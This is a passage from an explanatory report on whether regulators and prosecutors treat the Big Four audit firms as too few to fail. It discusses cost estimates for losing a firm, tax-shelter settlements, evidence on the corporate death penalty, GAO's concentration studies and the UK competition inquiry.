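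They then removed one of the Big Four from the list and let each company choose its next-best auditor. Each company's cost is the payment that would make it as well off as before. For example, if a company would need a $1 million discount to accept its second choice, losing its first choice costs it $1 million. The total across all companies is the loss of consumer surplus, the value that clients get from an audit beyond what they pay for it.

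| Estimate | 2013 working paper | 2015 published article |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lost choice | $1.2–1.8 billion | $1.4–1.8 billion |
| Higher fees from weaker competition, per year | $0.3–0.5 billion | $0.47–0.58 billion |

The published figures add up to a first-year cost of about $1.9 billion to $2.4 billion, compared with the $11 billion public companies paid in audit fees in 2010. The working paper's summary described the lost choice as a yearly cost, but the published article's summary dropped "per year", so multiplying that loss over many years would be a mistake. The fee increases could continue until new competitors appeared.

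According to the working paper, Gerakos and Syverson (2013), clients of the departing firm would lose an average of $1.3 million to $2.1 million each from no longer being able to choose it, while other companies would lose no more than about $30,000 each. PwC's exit would cost the most. After Andersen closed, fees rose by 0.15 percent for each percentage point of an industry's assets that it had audited. At that rate, fees would rise by 6 percent if a firm that audited 40 percent of an industry's assets closed.

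The real cost could be lower, because audit teams can take their knowledge of a client to a new firm, as many of Andersen's did. It could also be higher, because the estimates leave out private companies, foreign clients and services other than audits, and the researchers could not see which auditors each company was barred from hiring under independence rules. They also assumed that every company could hire a firm outside the Big Four. In a later article, *Audit firms face downward-sloping demand curves*, Gerakos and Syverson (2017) acknowledged that large clients might not be able to, although they had found similar preferences among companies of above-median size.

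The loss in consumer surplus also differs from the cost to society. Higher fees hurt clients but benefit the surviving audit firms. The measure excludes harm to investors and the disruption to financial markets that worried Cunningham.

These estimates show that an exit would be expensive, but not that the authorities could never justify one. The first-year cost is slightly below the $2.5 billion in tax that KPMG's clients evaded, though the government was recovering some of that money. The claim that closure is unthinkable therefore depends mostly on harms the model does not include, such as a market panic or companies left with no eligible auditor.

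### Later cases cited as restraint

Gerakos and Syverson thought the Justice Department had "probably" avoided charging large audit firms because of concentration. Besides KPMG, they cited EY's work for Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008. Lehman had used transactions known as Repo 105 to make its debts look smaller in its financial statements, and a court-appointed examiner reported that EY had assisted. The department brought no criminal charges against EY, though New York's attorney general sued it. Gerakos and Syverson were inferring the department's motive, and prosecutors might equally have doubted that they could prove a crime.

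In 2017 ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, went further and said the largest firms enjoyed a "too few to fail" regulatory "hall pass". But the same article described a lawsuit by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, seeking $1 billion from PwC over a failed bank. James Peterson, a former Andersen lawyer, had estimated that a bill of as little as $675 million could break up a Big Four firm's business in the Americas, according to Chicago Booth Review (2014). His estimate used financial results from 2011, so PwC might have been able to bear more by 2017, but the agency was still demanding a sum that might have threatened the firm.

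EY's 2013 tax shelter settlement is a closer match to KPMG's. EY sold four shelters to about 200 wealthy clients, who used them to try to defer, reduce or eliminate more than $2 billion in tax. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Agreement With Ernst & Young LLP* that some staff deliberately avoided creating documents that revealed the tax motive, and that some also lied to the IRS about it.

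EY admitted wrongdoing by certain partners and employees, paid $123 million and accepted permanent limits on its tax work. In return it received a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file no charge if the firm keeps to the terms. The agreement did not protect individuals, and prosecutors had already taken some former EY partners to trial.

The payment equalled EY's gross fees from the shelters, according to Fox Business' *Ernst & Young To Pay $123M To Resolve Probe*. In the deterrence formula, *F* therefore equals *g*, and the break-even probability is 100 percent. Even if EY had been certain of being caught, the payment would only have taken back its fees. The tax lawyer Robert Wood noted in *Ernst & Young's $123M Non-Prosecution Agreement Over Tax Shelters* (2013) that EY had also paid the IRS $15 million over the shelters in 2003. Even with that included, the break-even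 probability is 89 percent.

These terms fit Cunningham's theory, but a 2012 settlement with BDO, a smaller audit firm outside the Big Four, weakens it as an explanation. BDO admitted helping clients evade about $1.3 billion in tax. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge OKs deal between BDO USA and U.S. in tax-evasion case* (2012), prosecutors agreed to defer a conspiracy charge, which the court could dismiss after six months if BDO met its obligations. BDO's $50 million payment included a $34.4 million civil penalty, according to the IRS.

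| Firm | Year | Agreement | Payment | Tax involved | Payment as share of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 2005 | Deferred prosecution | $456 million | $2.5 billion | 18% |
| BDO | 2012 | Deferred prosecution | $50 million | $1.3 billion | 4% |
| EY | 2013 | Non-prosecution | $123 million | $2 billion | 6% |

BDO's closure would have left all of the Big Four in business, so fear of having only three large firms cannot explain its treatment. Prosecutors may have wanted to preserve a challenger firm, but they were also making similar deals outside accounting. Caplin & Drysdale's *Deferred Prosecution Agreements* counted 23 such agreements with major American companies from 2002 to 2005, compared with 11 in the previous ten years. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Crime Without Conviction* reports that Andersen received one in April 1996. There were still six large audit firms at the time.

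Cooperation may also explain why KPMG paid almost four times as much as EY over tax shelters that earned similar fees. KPMG had fought the government while EY and PwC settled early with the IRS, according to The New York Sun's *KPMG Set To Pay $456M To Avoid Prosecution*. EY had been cooperating with the criminal investigation since about 2003. KPMG and EY both belonged to the Big Four, so the number of remaining auditors cannot explain the difference.

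Ordinary settlement practice therefore explains the tax shelter cases at least as well as fear of losing another large firm. Prosecutors may have acted for both reasons, and the settlements do not show how they would treat a Big Four firm that committed a serious crime in its audit practice and refused to cooperate. Deterrence depends less on prosecutors' motives than on what partners expect, and a partner who looked at EY's settlement could reasonably expect the firm to survive and to pay back little more than it had earned.

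## The case that the danger of prosecuting large firms is overstated

After Andersen's collapse, many lawyers and prosecutors believed that a conviction, or even an indictment, could destroy a company. They called this the "corporate death penalty", or the Andersen effect. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, objected that nobody had studied what happens to companies after a conviction. His own study found that no publicly traded company had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. If the same is true of audit firms, prosecutors have less reason to spare the Big Four.

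### Markoff's study of convicted companies

Markoff, then a recent law graduate, took the publicly traded companies from law professor Brandon Garrett's public database of convicted organisations and traced what happened to each. His 2012 draft covered 51 companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*.

| What happened to the company | Number |
|---|---|
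| Still listed on the same exchange, with no merger or change of name | 36 |
| Merged or sold in favourable circumstances | 11 |
| Business failure | 4 |

Markoff concluded that none of the four failures could reasonably be blamed on the conviction. Such judgements are open to dispute, because a convicted company that fails usually has other problems too, as Andersen did. But even if he was wrong about all four, 47 of the 51 companies, or 92 percent, survived or found a buyer.

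The version published in 2013 covered 54 companies and again found no failure caused by a conviction. That result makes a high risk unlikely for companies like these, but it does not rule out a low one. If every conviction carried a 10 percent chance of destroying the company, a sample of 54 would contain no failures only about 0.3 percent of the time. With a 5 percent chance, that figure would be about 6 percent.

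Markoff concluded that prosecutors had drawn a general rule from one unusual firm. *DPA DOA* (Bourjaily, 2015) reports that the Justice Department made 308 deferred or non-prosecution agreements with companies from 2000 to the start of 2015. Supporters defended these agreements as a way to avoid another Andersen and to make companies reform. Markoff replied that prosecutors could get reforms from a convicted company too. Of the 54 plea agreements he studied, 13 required compliance programmes, most of them as detailed as those in deferred prosecution agreements, and four provided for a monitor. About three-quarters of the pleas, however, required no compliance programme.

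It is also unclear which kind of settlement improves behaviour more. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of corporate prosecutions, links deferred and non-prosecution agreements to less crime and accounting misconduct afterwards. But companies with these agreements were more likely to break regulations later than companies that pleaded guilty.

The main objection to Markoff's study is that prosecutors may have offered deferred prosecution agreements to the fragile companies and convicted only the sturdy ones. In that case, no convicted company would have failed even if the Andersen effect were real. Markoff considered this explanation and rejected it, but his sample contained no publicly traded financial companies, the group that prosecutors were most afraid to convict.

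Bourjaily, who wanted Congress to ban deferred agreements for companies, used later cases to answer the objection that prosecuting large firms is too dangerous. In 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping clients evade tax, and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to violating American sanctions and was fined $8.9 billion. Both banks stayed in business, though UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023. But regulators had helped them survive. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty only after prosecutors had arranged for it to keep its American licences, and both banks had to ask the Department of Labor for permission to continue managing American pension money.

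The investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert is a possible counterexample. It pleaded guilty to felonies in 1989, and its parent company filed for bankruptcy early the next year. As with Andersen, the timing alone does not prove that the criminal case caused the failure.

### Whether the finding applies to audit firms

Markoff's sample included only publicly traded companies, so it could not include the Big Four or Andersen, which a jury convicted in 2002, well within the period he studied. His finding is therefore consistent with the view that a conviction destroys audit firms, but it provides no direct evidence for or against that view.

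Audit firms differ from most of these companies because an auditor's signature has little value if investors do not believe it. Samuel Buell, one of the prosecutors who tried the Andersen case, wrote in a 2016 book that the Big Five were "exceptionally at risk among professional partnerships" because their main service depended on a reputation for honesty (quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*). A drug company's customers may go on buying a medicine that works, whatever they think of the maker. Eli Lilly, for example, survived a guilty plea over misbranded drugs, as the columnist Holding pointed out in *Crime still pays*.

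KPMG admitted to fraud in 2005 and went on auditing listed companies. In *Does Conviction Matter?*, Alexander and Arlen argue that a crime damages a company's business when it gives customers, lenders or suppliers reason to fear they will be harmed themselves. This may explain why KPMG survived, since its crime was in its tax practice, while Andersen's staff had destroyed papers from an audit. Alexander and Arlen also argue that a conviction does no more harm to a company's reputation than a deferred prosecution agreement that discloses the same facts and requires the same reforms. If they are right, a guilty plea need not frighten audit clients any more than KPMG's deferred prosecution agreement did. But their argument concerns large companies whose owners do not run them, whereas an audit firm's partners both own and run it.

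A bigger difference is that most companies can go on selling their products after a conviction, while a convicted audit firm faces automatic suspension from practice by the SEC. Alexander and Arlen note that federal agencies can usually exempt a company from such "mandatory" consequences. Prosecutors could therefore try to agree with the SEC on reinstatement before an audit firm pleads guilty, much as they settled Credit Suisse's licences in advance. The firm would also need to keep its state licences. No one has tried this with a Big Four firm in the United States, so nobody knows whether clients would wait for the outcome.

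Audit firms can also lose their business faster than most companies because they depend on partners and staff, who can join a rival and take clients with them, as many did when Andersen fell. A manufacturer would still own its factories and patents if its managers left. But today's clients might find it harder to leave than Andersen's did, since they have only three other large firms to choose from. That could slow a firm's loss of clients, although it would also make a suspension more harmful.

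Markoff's own advice allows for these differences. In the draft, he proposed that prosecutors ask whether a conviction would threaten a company's core business, and use deferred prosecution agreements only if it would. Auditing listed companies is part of the core business of every Big Four firm, so each would probably qualify for a deferred agreement. His study is a good argument for convicting more companies in general, but it offers little support for convicting an audit firm.

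Buell accepted that audit firms were fragile but argued that prosecutors must still charge them when the two sides cannot agree on a settlement, or companies will face no credible risk of criminal liability. By his account, Andersen refused a deferred prosecution agreement both before and after the indictment. Its lawyers had proposed one of their own in March 2002, so the dispute was probably over the terms. Bourjaily reports that Andersen objected to how much power the Justice Department would have had over it. On this view, the lesson of Andersen is that a fragile firm should settle, and a firm will do so only if it believes prosecutors would otherwise charge it.

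Amlie and Mitschow (2004), in *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate*, went further and judged Andersen's "death penalty" justified. They applied the arguments for and against capital punishment to the firm, and found that some of the strongest objections lose their force because a firm is not a human being. That answers a moral objection to closing a firm, but the firm's clients would still need another auditor.

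### Whether punishing individuals can replace closing the firm

If closing an audit firm would do too much harm, prosecutors could punish the people responsible instead. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement 2008) gives a reason why this might deter partners better. A firm can close only once, so the threat of closure does less to deter a partner who expects colleagues to bring the firm down anyway.

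Suppose a partner would lose $2 million if the firm closed, and could gain $150,000 from an offence that carries a 10 percent chance of closing it. If all her colleagues obey the law, the offence has an expected cost of $200,000, so she is better off obeying it too. But if her colleagues' offences already give the firm a 50 percent chance of closing, her own offence makes a difference only if the firm would otherwise have survived. Its expected cost falls to $100,000, and she is better off breaking the law. A personal fine of $2 million, with the same 10 percent chance of being imposed, would have an expected cost of $200,000 whatever her colleagues did.

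Hamdani and Klement add that a firm that cannot prevent every offence may spend less on supervision, since a single offence could still close it. They recommend financial penalties for firms, with criminal liability only where wrongdoing is pervasive. Their argument matters most when partners think closure is fairly likely. If colleagues' conduct created only a 2 percent chance of closure, the partner's expected cost would fall from $200,000 to $196,000, which would hardly affect her decision. Partners who believe their firm is too important to close are closer to the 2 percent case.

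Fines on the firm have a different weakness, which Werle illustrates with a hypothetical bank in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail*. The bank can make $500 million from an illegal scheme, with a 10 percent chance of being caught. Only a fine of $5 billion would remove the expected profit, but the bank's managers know that regulators think a fine of $2 billion or more could set off a financial crisis. The expected fine is therefore at most 10 percent of $2 billion, or $200 million, which leaves an expected profit of $300 million. Werle concludes that the managers themselves must fear prison or limits on their future work. Yet from 2001 to 2014, prosecutors charged individuals in only 34 percent of the 306 cases they settled with companies.

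Prosecutors often need the company's help to identify the individuals responsible. Werle predicts that a company too important to punish fully will have little reason to help. KPMG did cooperate against its former partners, but only under a threat of indictment that it took seriously. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) likewise treats corporate liability as vital to deterring individuals. Punishing individuals therefore seems to work better alongside a credible penalty for the firm than instead of one, although that penalty need not close the firm.

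### What happens to auditors whom regulators punish

The SEC may already go easier on the largest audit firms. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that it was less likely to name them than smaller firms in fraud cases, after controlling for the severity of the fraud and the kinds of clients each group attracts. Class action lawyers were equally likely to pursue both. If the SEC spares large firms, deterrence depends more on the consequences for individual auditors.

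*Consequences for Culpable Auditors* (Krishnan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracks the careers of 465 auditors whom the SEC or the PCAOB named in enforcement actions between 2003 and 2019, about 27 a year. Between 38 and 73 percent of them left their firms within a year, three to four times the rate among similar auditors who had not been named.

The range is wide because it covers auditors in very different situations. Fox School of Business' *Consequences for Culpable Auditors* (2026), a summary of the study, explains that the consequences varied with the regulator, the size of the firm and the auditor's role. A working paper from 2023, which put the range at 40 to 73 percent, gave figures for how many auditors stayed. Ho, in *What Are the Consequences of Auditors Subject to Regulatory Enforcement Actions?*, reported them, and they imply these departure rates:

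| Regulator | Left a Big Four firm | Left another firm |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | 74% | 62% |
| PCAOB | 72% | 53% |

The regulator and firm size explain only part of the range, since even the lowest rate in the table is above 50 percent. Partners were less likely to leave than other auditors, and people whom regulators had suspended were more likely to leave. These differences may account for the lower figures.

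Krishnan and colleagues found that 83 percent of the named auditors who left Big Four firms also left the profession, compared with 58 percent of those in the comparison group who left. Many of those who left the Big Four took senior or mid-level finance jobs at private companies. At smaller firms, about 77 percent of the named auditors who left stayed in public accounting, a higher share than in the comparison group. Property records showed no marked difference between the named auditors and the comparison group in signs of financial distress, such as home sales.

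According to Ho, the main official penalty was suspension, which about 90 percent of the auditors received. Roughly a fifth of the cases ended in a permanent suspension. Fines were less common and usually ranged from $10,000 to $50,000, or 7 to 8 percent of a partner's annual income. The data end in 2019, before the PCAOB imposed record fines under Erica Williams, who became its chair in 2022.

These results show that enforcement can disrupt an auditor's career, but not whether it changed the firm's incentives. A firm can dismiss a partner and keep the client, the fees and the bonus system that encouraged the misconduct. Some auditors may also leave because they are suspended and can no longer do the job. The researchers found no strong evidence that auditors were more likely to leave after more serious misconduct. They inferred that some firms overlook misconduct when an auditor is valuable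 enough.

Better evidence would come from a firm's later audits. *Auditors Under Fire*, a study of Chinese audit firms, found that after clients had to correct their accounts, such corrections fell more at firms that disciplined auditors than at firms that did not. The firms that imposed discipline may also have been improving in other ways. Firms were more likely to discipline auditors in less concentrated markets, so having only four large firms may weaken the internal discipline that could make punishing individuals effective.

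## The case that four firms are enough: the US government studies

A few months after Arthur Andersen's indictment, Congress used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to order GAO to study why the large audit firms had merged and how the mergers had affected competition, including audit fees, audit quality, companies' ability to raise money and smaller firms' chances of winning large clients. GAO reported in July 2003 and returned to the subject on its own initiative in January 2008. In both studies it found little sign that having four large firms was harming their clients, but it warned about losing another.

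### Market shares in 2003

Few figures on audit fees were public before 2001, so GAO measured the market mainly by clients' sales. It took each company's auditor and sales from *Who Audits America*, a directory of public companies. It took the numbers of partners and staff from *Public Accounting Report*, a trade publication to which the audit firms reported their own figures.

| Year | Public companies audited by the four largest firms | Sales audited by the four largest firms | Sales audited by their main rivals |
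|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 51% | 63% | 35% (four firms) |
| 1997 | 65% | 71% | 28% (two firms) |
| 2002 | 78% | 99% | No significant rivals |

The Big Four audited just over 78 percent of American public companies in 2002, and those companies made 99 percent of public company sales. Smaller firms audited the rest, which included almost no large companies.

Economists call a market a tight oligopoly when four sellers have more than 60 percent of it and others find it hard to enter. The audit market fit that description, but so did the American markets for breakfast cereal, beer and rental cars. GAO pointed out that such markets can still be quite competitive, and looked for a way to test whether the audit market was competitive.

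### Simulating competition on price

GAO used a model that business professors Rajib Doogar and Robert Easley had published in 1998. They updated it with data on 5,448 industrial companies and simulated a market in which clients cared only about price.

In the model, each audit firm has a fixed number of partners and hires as many staff as it needs. Its cost for an audit depends on its ratio of staff to partners and on the amount of work involved, which is determined by the client's size. Every firm bids its own cost for every client. The lowest bidder wins and charges a fee equal to the second-lowest bid. The model leaves out reputation, industry expertise, overseas offices and lawsuits.

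Suppose three firms could audit a company at a cost of $1 million, $1.1 million and $1.3 million. The cheapest firm wins the work and charges $1.1 million. But if the second firm is already the company's auditor, and switching would add 15 percent to a new auditor's cost, the first firm's cost rises to $1.15 million and the company keeps its current auditor.

The simulated market was about as concentrated as the real one. The Big Four won 64 percent of companies in the simulation, compared with 62.2 percent in reality. Among companies with assets above $250 million, they won 96.3 percent in the simulation and 97 percent in reality. GAO therefore concluded that a high market share did not prove weak competition, because firms competing only on price could have won a similar share.

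The model was less accurate about individual firms. In a version that measured market share by the logarithm of clients' assets, and in which changing auditor cost nothing, the results were:

| Firm | Actual share, 2002 | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | 19.0% | 22.4% |
| EY | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| Deloitte | 14.9% | 22.0% |
| KPMG | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Big Four total | 68.0% | 70.2% |

The simulated shares came closer to the actual ones when changing auditors was expensive, partly because fewer clients moved. At a switching cost of 20 percent or more, the Big Four's shares did not change, so the match is not evidence for or against competition.

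The simulation also assumes that the firms compete on price, so although it removes one argument against the Big Four, it cannot show that they competed or detect collusion. Four firms that had quietly agreed not to pursue each other's clients could have the same market shares as four that competed hard.

Research on past fees offered more direct evidence, showing that fees had stayed flat or fallen for several years after the 1989 mergers. Some experts, however, thought firms had sold audits cheaply to win consulting work. The new independence rules restricted that work, and GAO warned that past behaviour might not reliably predict future prices.

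Of the 148 large companies that had answered GAO's survey by July 2003, 94 percent of those that gave a number said they would have three or fewer alternatives if they changed auditor, and 42 percent said they did not have enough options. Yet 54 of the 71 companies that answered a question about steps to create more choice favoured leaving the matter to the market.

### The market in 2006

When GAO published *Audits of Public Companies* in 2008, companies had been disclosing their audit fees for several years. The Big Four collected 94 percent of those fees in 2006, with PwC at 30.3 percent, EY at 23.5 percent, Deloitte at 21.2 percent and KPMG at 19.4 percent. The HHI was about 2,300, slightly below the 2,390 that GAO calculated from fees for 2002. The earlier study's higher figure of 2,566 came from a different database.

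The small decline hid a large change among smaller clients:

| Client's annual revenue | Big Four share of companies, 2002 | Big Four share of companies, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 44% | 22% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 90% | 71% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 95% | 92% |
| Over $1 billion | 98% | 98% |

The Big Four had been short of staff after taking on Andersen's clients and the extra work that Sarbanes-Oxley required. They resigned from some smaller audits and raised their fees on others until the clients left. The market for smaller companies' audits was therefore more competitive by 2006, but companies with more than $1 billion in revenue depended on the Big Four as much as before.

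### What companies and audit firms said

GAO drew a random sample of 595 public companies in 2007, grouped by size and by whether they had recently changed auditor. It sent a survey mainly to the chairs of their audit committees, which choose the auditor. After removing 29 ineligible companies, it had 406 usable replies, a weighted response rate of 73 percent.

Among Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, 82 percent saw their choice as limited to three or fewer firms. That is close to what one would expect, since the question excluded the current auditor. A Big Four client that would consider only other Big Four firms could name at most three.

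About 60 percent of large companies thought competition for their audits was insufficient, while about 70 percent of small companies thought it was sufficient. Only 98 large companies replied, and the margin of error was up to 12 percentage points, so the true share could have been slightly under half. Even so, many of the companies that would have the most trouble replacing a Big Four auditor were dissatisfied with the competition.

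GAO interviewed the Big Four and surveyed all 434 other eligible audit firms with at least one public client. It received 251 replies but reported only the 118 from firms with five or more public clients, because too few of the smallest firms had answered. Roughly three-quarters of the 118 did not want more large public companies as clients, so the study gave little reason to expect new rivals for the Big Four.

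### The fee model

Audit fees had risen steeply. Between 2000 and 2006 the median fee, measured against the client's assets, almost tripled for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. To find out whether concentration was responsible, GAO compared the fees of more than 12,000 companies over those seven years. In simplified form, its main model was:

ln(*fee*ᵢₜ) = *a*ᵢ + *y*ₜ + *b* ln(*HHI*ᵢₜ) + *c* ln(*S*ᵢₜ) + other factors + *e*ᵢₜ

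Here *i* is the company and *t* is the year. The term *a* covers lasting features of a company that affect its fee, such as the way it is managed, so the model in effect compares each company with itself over time. The term *y* covers changes that affect every company in a given year. *HHI* measures concentration among the auditors of the company's industry, and *S* is the share of that industry's fees that goes to the company's own auditor. The other factors include the company's assets, any losses and whether it had an audit of its internal controls. The term *e* is the unexplained remainder.

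If concentration raised fees, *b* would be clearly above zero, but for companies in general it was not. For large companies, a 10 percent rise in the HHI was associated with a fee increase of about 0.5 percent, compared with about 45 percent for an internal control audit, which Sarbanes-Oxley had introduced. GAO estimated that Andersen's collapse, which increased the HHI by about 18 percent, had raised large companies' fees by less than 1 percent. Even this small effect disappeared when the sample contained only large companies.

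The model is good evidence that new audit requirements mattered more than differences in concentration between industries. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of firms in the country. If Andersen's collapse had raised fees for every company at once, the increase would have appeared in the year term *y*, along with the effects of Sarbanes-Oxley, and not in *b*.

An industry's HHI also leaves out firms that could bid but have few clients there. The HHI for audits of utilities was above 3,500, far higher than for the market as a whole, but a utility unhappy with its audit fee could still approach all of the Big Four. If one of them closed, the utility would have one fewer firm to approach.

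The results for *S* were harder to interpret. Auditors with a large share of an industry charged higher fees, which might reflect either market power or expertise. GAO found a similar premium among small companies, which had many audit firms to choose from, and concluded that clients were probably paying for expertise. The consultancy Oxera had attributed a similar pattern in Britain to market power. GAO's conclusion depends on the market for small companies having been competitive, and GAO acknowledged that its data could not show that fees were competitive overall.

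### Why GAO recommended no action

GAO found "no compelling need to take action" in 2008 and made no recommendations. It gave two reasons: there was little evidence that concentration was doing significant harm, and every remedy it reviewed had serious drawbacks or seemed unlikely to achieve much. The main proposals were these:

| Proposal | Intended benefit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies change audit firm periodically | More chances for smaller firms to bid | Large companies would probably rotate among the Big Four |
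| Make audit firms publish their finances | Evidence of excessive profits | The accounts might not show whether fees were too high |
| Break up the largest firms | More than four firms able to audit large companies | High costs and a loss of expertise |
| Cap auditors' liability | Less risk that a lawsuit destroys a firm | Less careful audits and less compensation for investors |
| Punish individuals instead of firms | Less risk that a prosecution destroys a firm | Firms might feel free to commit fraud |
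| Insure financial statements | Insurers, not auditors, would bear most claims | Insurers might be unwilling or unqualified |
| Let outsiders own audit firms | Money for smaller firms to expand | Owners might put profit before independence |
| Set up a shared office of technical experts | Specialist advice for smaller firms | Experts were scarce, and the office could face lawsuits |
| Accredit audit firms | Better-known alternatives to the Big Four | Cost and paperwork for the firms |

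None of the remedies had wide support among the companies, audit firms, investors, academics and former regulators whom GAO consulted. In its 2003 survey, 79 percent of the large companies that responded opposed breaking up the biggest firms. Such opinions are useful on practical matters like cost, but many of those consulted had something to lose. A company may reasonably oppose a break-up that disrupts its own audit even if investors as a whole would benefit from having more firms. A lack of support is therefore not strong evidence that a remedy would fail.

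In discussing the proposal to punish individuals, GAO asked Justice Department officials whether they had considered the consequences of a firm's failure when deciding how to handle tax shelter cases at KPMG and EY. The officials declined to comment. In 2003, GAO had also been unable to determine how much the department's antitrust experts had influenced the decision to indict Andersen.

### The loss of another firm

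Few large clients change auditor in an ordinary year, so low fees in such a year do not show that the market could absorb the loss of a firm. GAO counted only 102 changes of auditor by Fortune 1000 companies between January 2003 and June 2007. Among public companies of all sizes, 561 moved from one Big Four firm to another in those four and a half years. By contrast, the Big Four took on 938 former Andersen clients in the 15 months to December 2002.

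Andersen's case shows that a transfer on this scale is possible. Of the 1,085 former clients that GAO traced, 87 percent went to the Big Four, including all but one of the 86 with assets above $5 billion. But those clients could choose among four large firms. If KPMG had closed in 2006, its clients, which paid nearly a fifth of all audit fees, would have had only three to choose from. Independence rules could have excluded some of those firms, since 96 percent of large companies bought services other than audits from at least one of the Big Four.

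GAO simulated the closure of the smallest of the four firms and distributed its clients in the same proportions as Andersen's. The HHI rose roughly 30 percent, from 2,300 to about 3,000. Under the fee model's estimate for large companies, that increase would raise fees by only about 1.5 percent, but the estimate comes from years with at least four large firms, and the remaining three might behave differently. The simulation also assumed that the surviving firms would keep all their existing clients. If they dropped smaller ones to make room, as they had after Andersen's collapse, concentration would rise less but more companies would have to find a new auditor.

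GAO warned that large companies might be left with only one or two choices of auditor, fees could rise and some audits might not be done on time. It also thought that a firm convicted of a felony would probably fail. These warnings are consistent with its advice to take no immediate action, which was based on how much harm concentration was already doing. They do not support the conclusion that the authorities could safely close one of the four.

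GAO had addressed punishment more directly in its 2003 study, advising regulators and prosecutors to consider how a penalty would affect the audit market and, where appropriate, to hold partners and employees responsible rather than the whole firm. But GAO thought it "equally important" not to let firms believe they were "too few to fail", because that belief would create moral hazard. It did not explain how to protect a firm from closure without encouraging that belief.

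It did suggest that agencies could draw up contingency plans for the loss of a firm. By 2008 the SEC was discussing such plans with foreign regulators, and GAO noted that the SEC could again extend filing deadlines, as it had for Andersen's clients. An extension would not help a company that had no eligible auditor left.

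## The case for making more competitors: British and European reforms

GAO saw no compelling need to act in 2008, but after the financial crisis European and British authorities decided that action was needed. Auditors had given no public warning before large banks collapsed, and reformers began looking for ways to get more firms to audit large companies. If they succeeded, companies would have more alternatives when one firm closed, and the authorities would have less reason to shield a guilty firm from closure. By 2018 the reforms had made companies change auditor much more often, but usually to another of the Big Four.

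### The Green Paper and the Lords inquiry

In October 2010 the European Commission published a Green Paper (a consultation document) on auditing. The Big Four collected more than 90 percent of the fees for listed companies' audits in most EU member states. The Commission feared that the collapse of one of them could disrupt the whole market, and it asked whether governments should reverse the audit firm mergers of the previous two decades.

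Its main idea for creating competitors was to make each large company hire a consortium of audit firms that included at least one smaller firm. The smaller firm would gain experience of large clients. If one member of the consortium failed, the other could continue the audit until the company made permanent arrangements. France already required listed companies to appoint two audit firms, which shared the work and signed the report together.

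The Commission also considered making companies invite competing bids and change audit firms after a fixed period. Partners would also have to give up the client, so that they could not keep the work by moving to the new firm. The Commission wanted to tackle loan agreements in which a bank required the borrower to use one of the Big Four.

In 2010 the Big Four audited 99 of the companies in the FTSE 100, the hundred largest on the London Stock Exchange, and about 240 of the next 250, according to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Auditors* (2011). A FTSE 100 company kept its auditor for an average of 48 years, so only about two of the hundred changed auditor in a typical year. Large British banks had even less choice, because EY did not audit them. The committee said that losing one of the four would lead to a "wholly unacceptable" degree of concentration.

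Witnesses disagreed about whether the market was working. Ashley Almanza, who chaired a group of FTSE 100 finance directors, said that audit firms knew their clients had a choice, and that this knowledge was often enough to keep prices fair and quality high. Guy Jubb of Standard Life Investments worried about the lack of choice and no longer trusted market forces to correct it. Investors rely on auditors to check what finance directors report, so finance directors' satisfaction is not good evidence that investors are getting the audit they need.

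The committee called for an investigation by the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer and competition agency. The agency held meetings to find out whether workable remedies existed, and in October 2011 it referred the market for a full competition inquiry, according to *Statutory audit services market investigation* (2014) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which later took over the agency's competition work.

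### Why companies rarely switched

The Competition Commission's *Statutory audit services for large companies market investigation* (2013) covered the FTSE 350, the 350 largest listed companies. The Commission tested several "theories of harm", or explanations of how a market might be failing its customers, and accepted two.

According to the first, audit firms had power over their clients because the clients rarely considered leaving. Some 67 percent of FTSE 100 companies had kept the same auditor for more than ten years, and 31 percent for more than twenty. From 2001 to 2010, only about ten FTSE 350 companies a year put their audit out to tender, inviting firms to compete for it.

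The Competition Commission found three reasons why companies were reluctant to change auditors. Managers had to spend a lot of time choosing a new auditor and teaching it about the business. The company would also lose the old auditor's knowledge, which could make the new firm's first few audits less efficient and more prone to error. Finally, companies could not judge the quality of an audit before buying it, so they could not tell whether changing would be worth the effort. If a client complained, the current auditor usually had a chance to fix the problem before facing any rival.

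Companies that held a tender or changed auditor paid less on average, but the saving faded over about three years. Suppose a tender cuts a £1 million fee by 10 percent, or £100,000, in the first year, and the saving shrinks to £67,000 in the second year and £33,000 in the third. The company saves £200,000 in all. KPMG estimated that a tender cost a FTSE 350 company an average of about £440,000 in managers' time. With the same percentage savings, a company would recover that cost only if its original fee were at least £2.2 million. KPMG opposed compulsory tenders, and the Competition Commission could not reliably value the managers' time. But even a much lower cost could explain why many companies kept their auditor.

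Rare tenders also kept out challenger firms. Companies wanted an auditor with a long record of FTSE 350 work, which only the Big Four had. A challenger could have invested in building its expertise, but it could not predict when a suitable client would next invite bids.

### Whom auditors tried to please

The second theory concerned whose interests auditors served. Shareholders are the main customers of an audit, but the Competition Commission found that they played little part in choosing the auditor and that managers had great influence. Managers sometimes wanted to make the company's results look better than they were, and auditors wanted to keep the client.

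A company's managers might prefer to delay reporting a £20 million loss on a failing contract until the following year. Their auditor could lose the client by insisting on reporting it now, but might never face any consequences for accepting the delay, because shareholders see a standard report and not the argument that came before it.

The Competition Commission had less evidence for this theory than for the first. It acknowledged that a loss of independence would be hard to detect, and relied mainly on the firms' incentives and on inspections that had found auditors too ready to accept managers' explanations. It recognised that auditors had reasons to stand up to managers, including the need to protect their reputation, but did not think these were strong enough.

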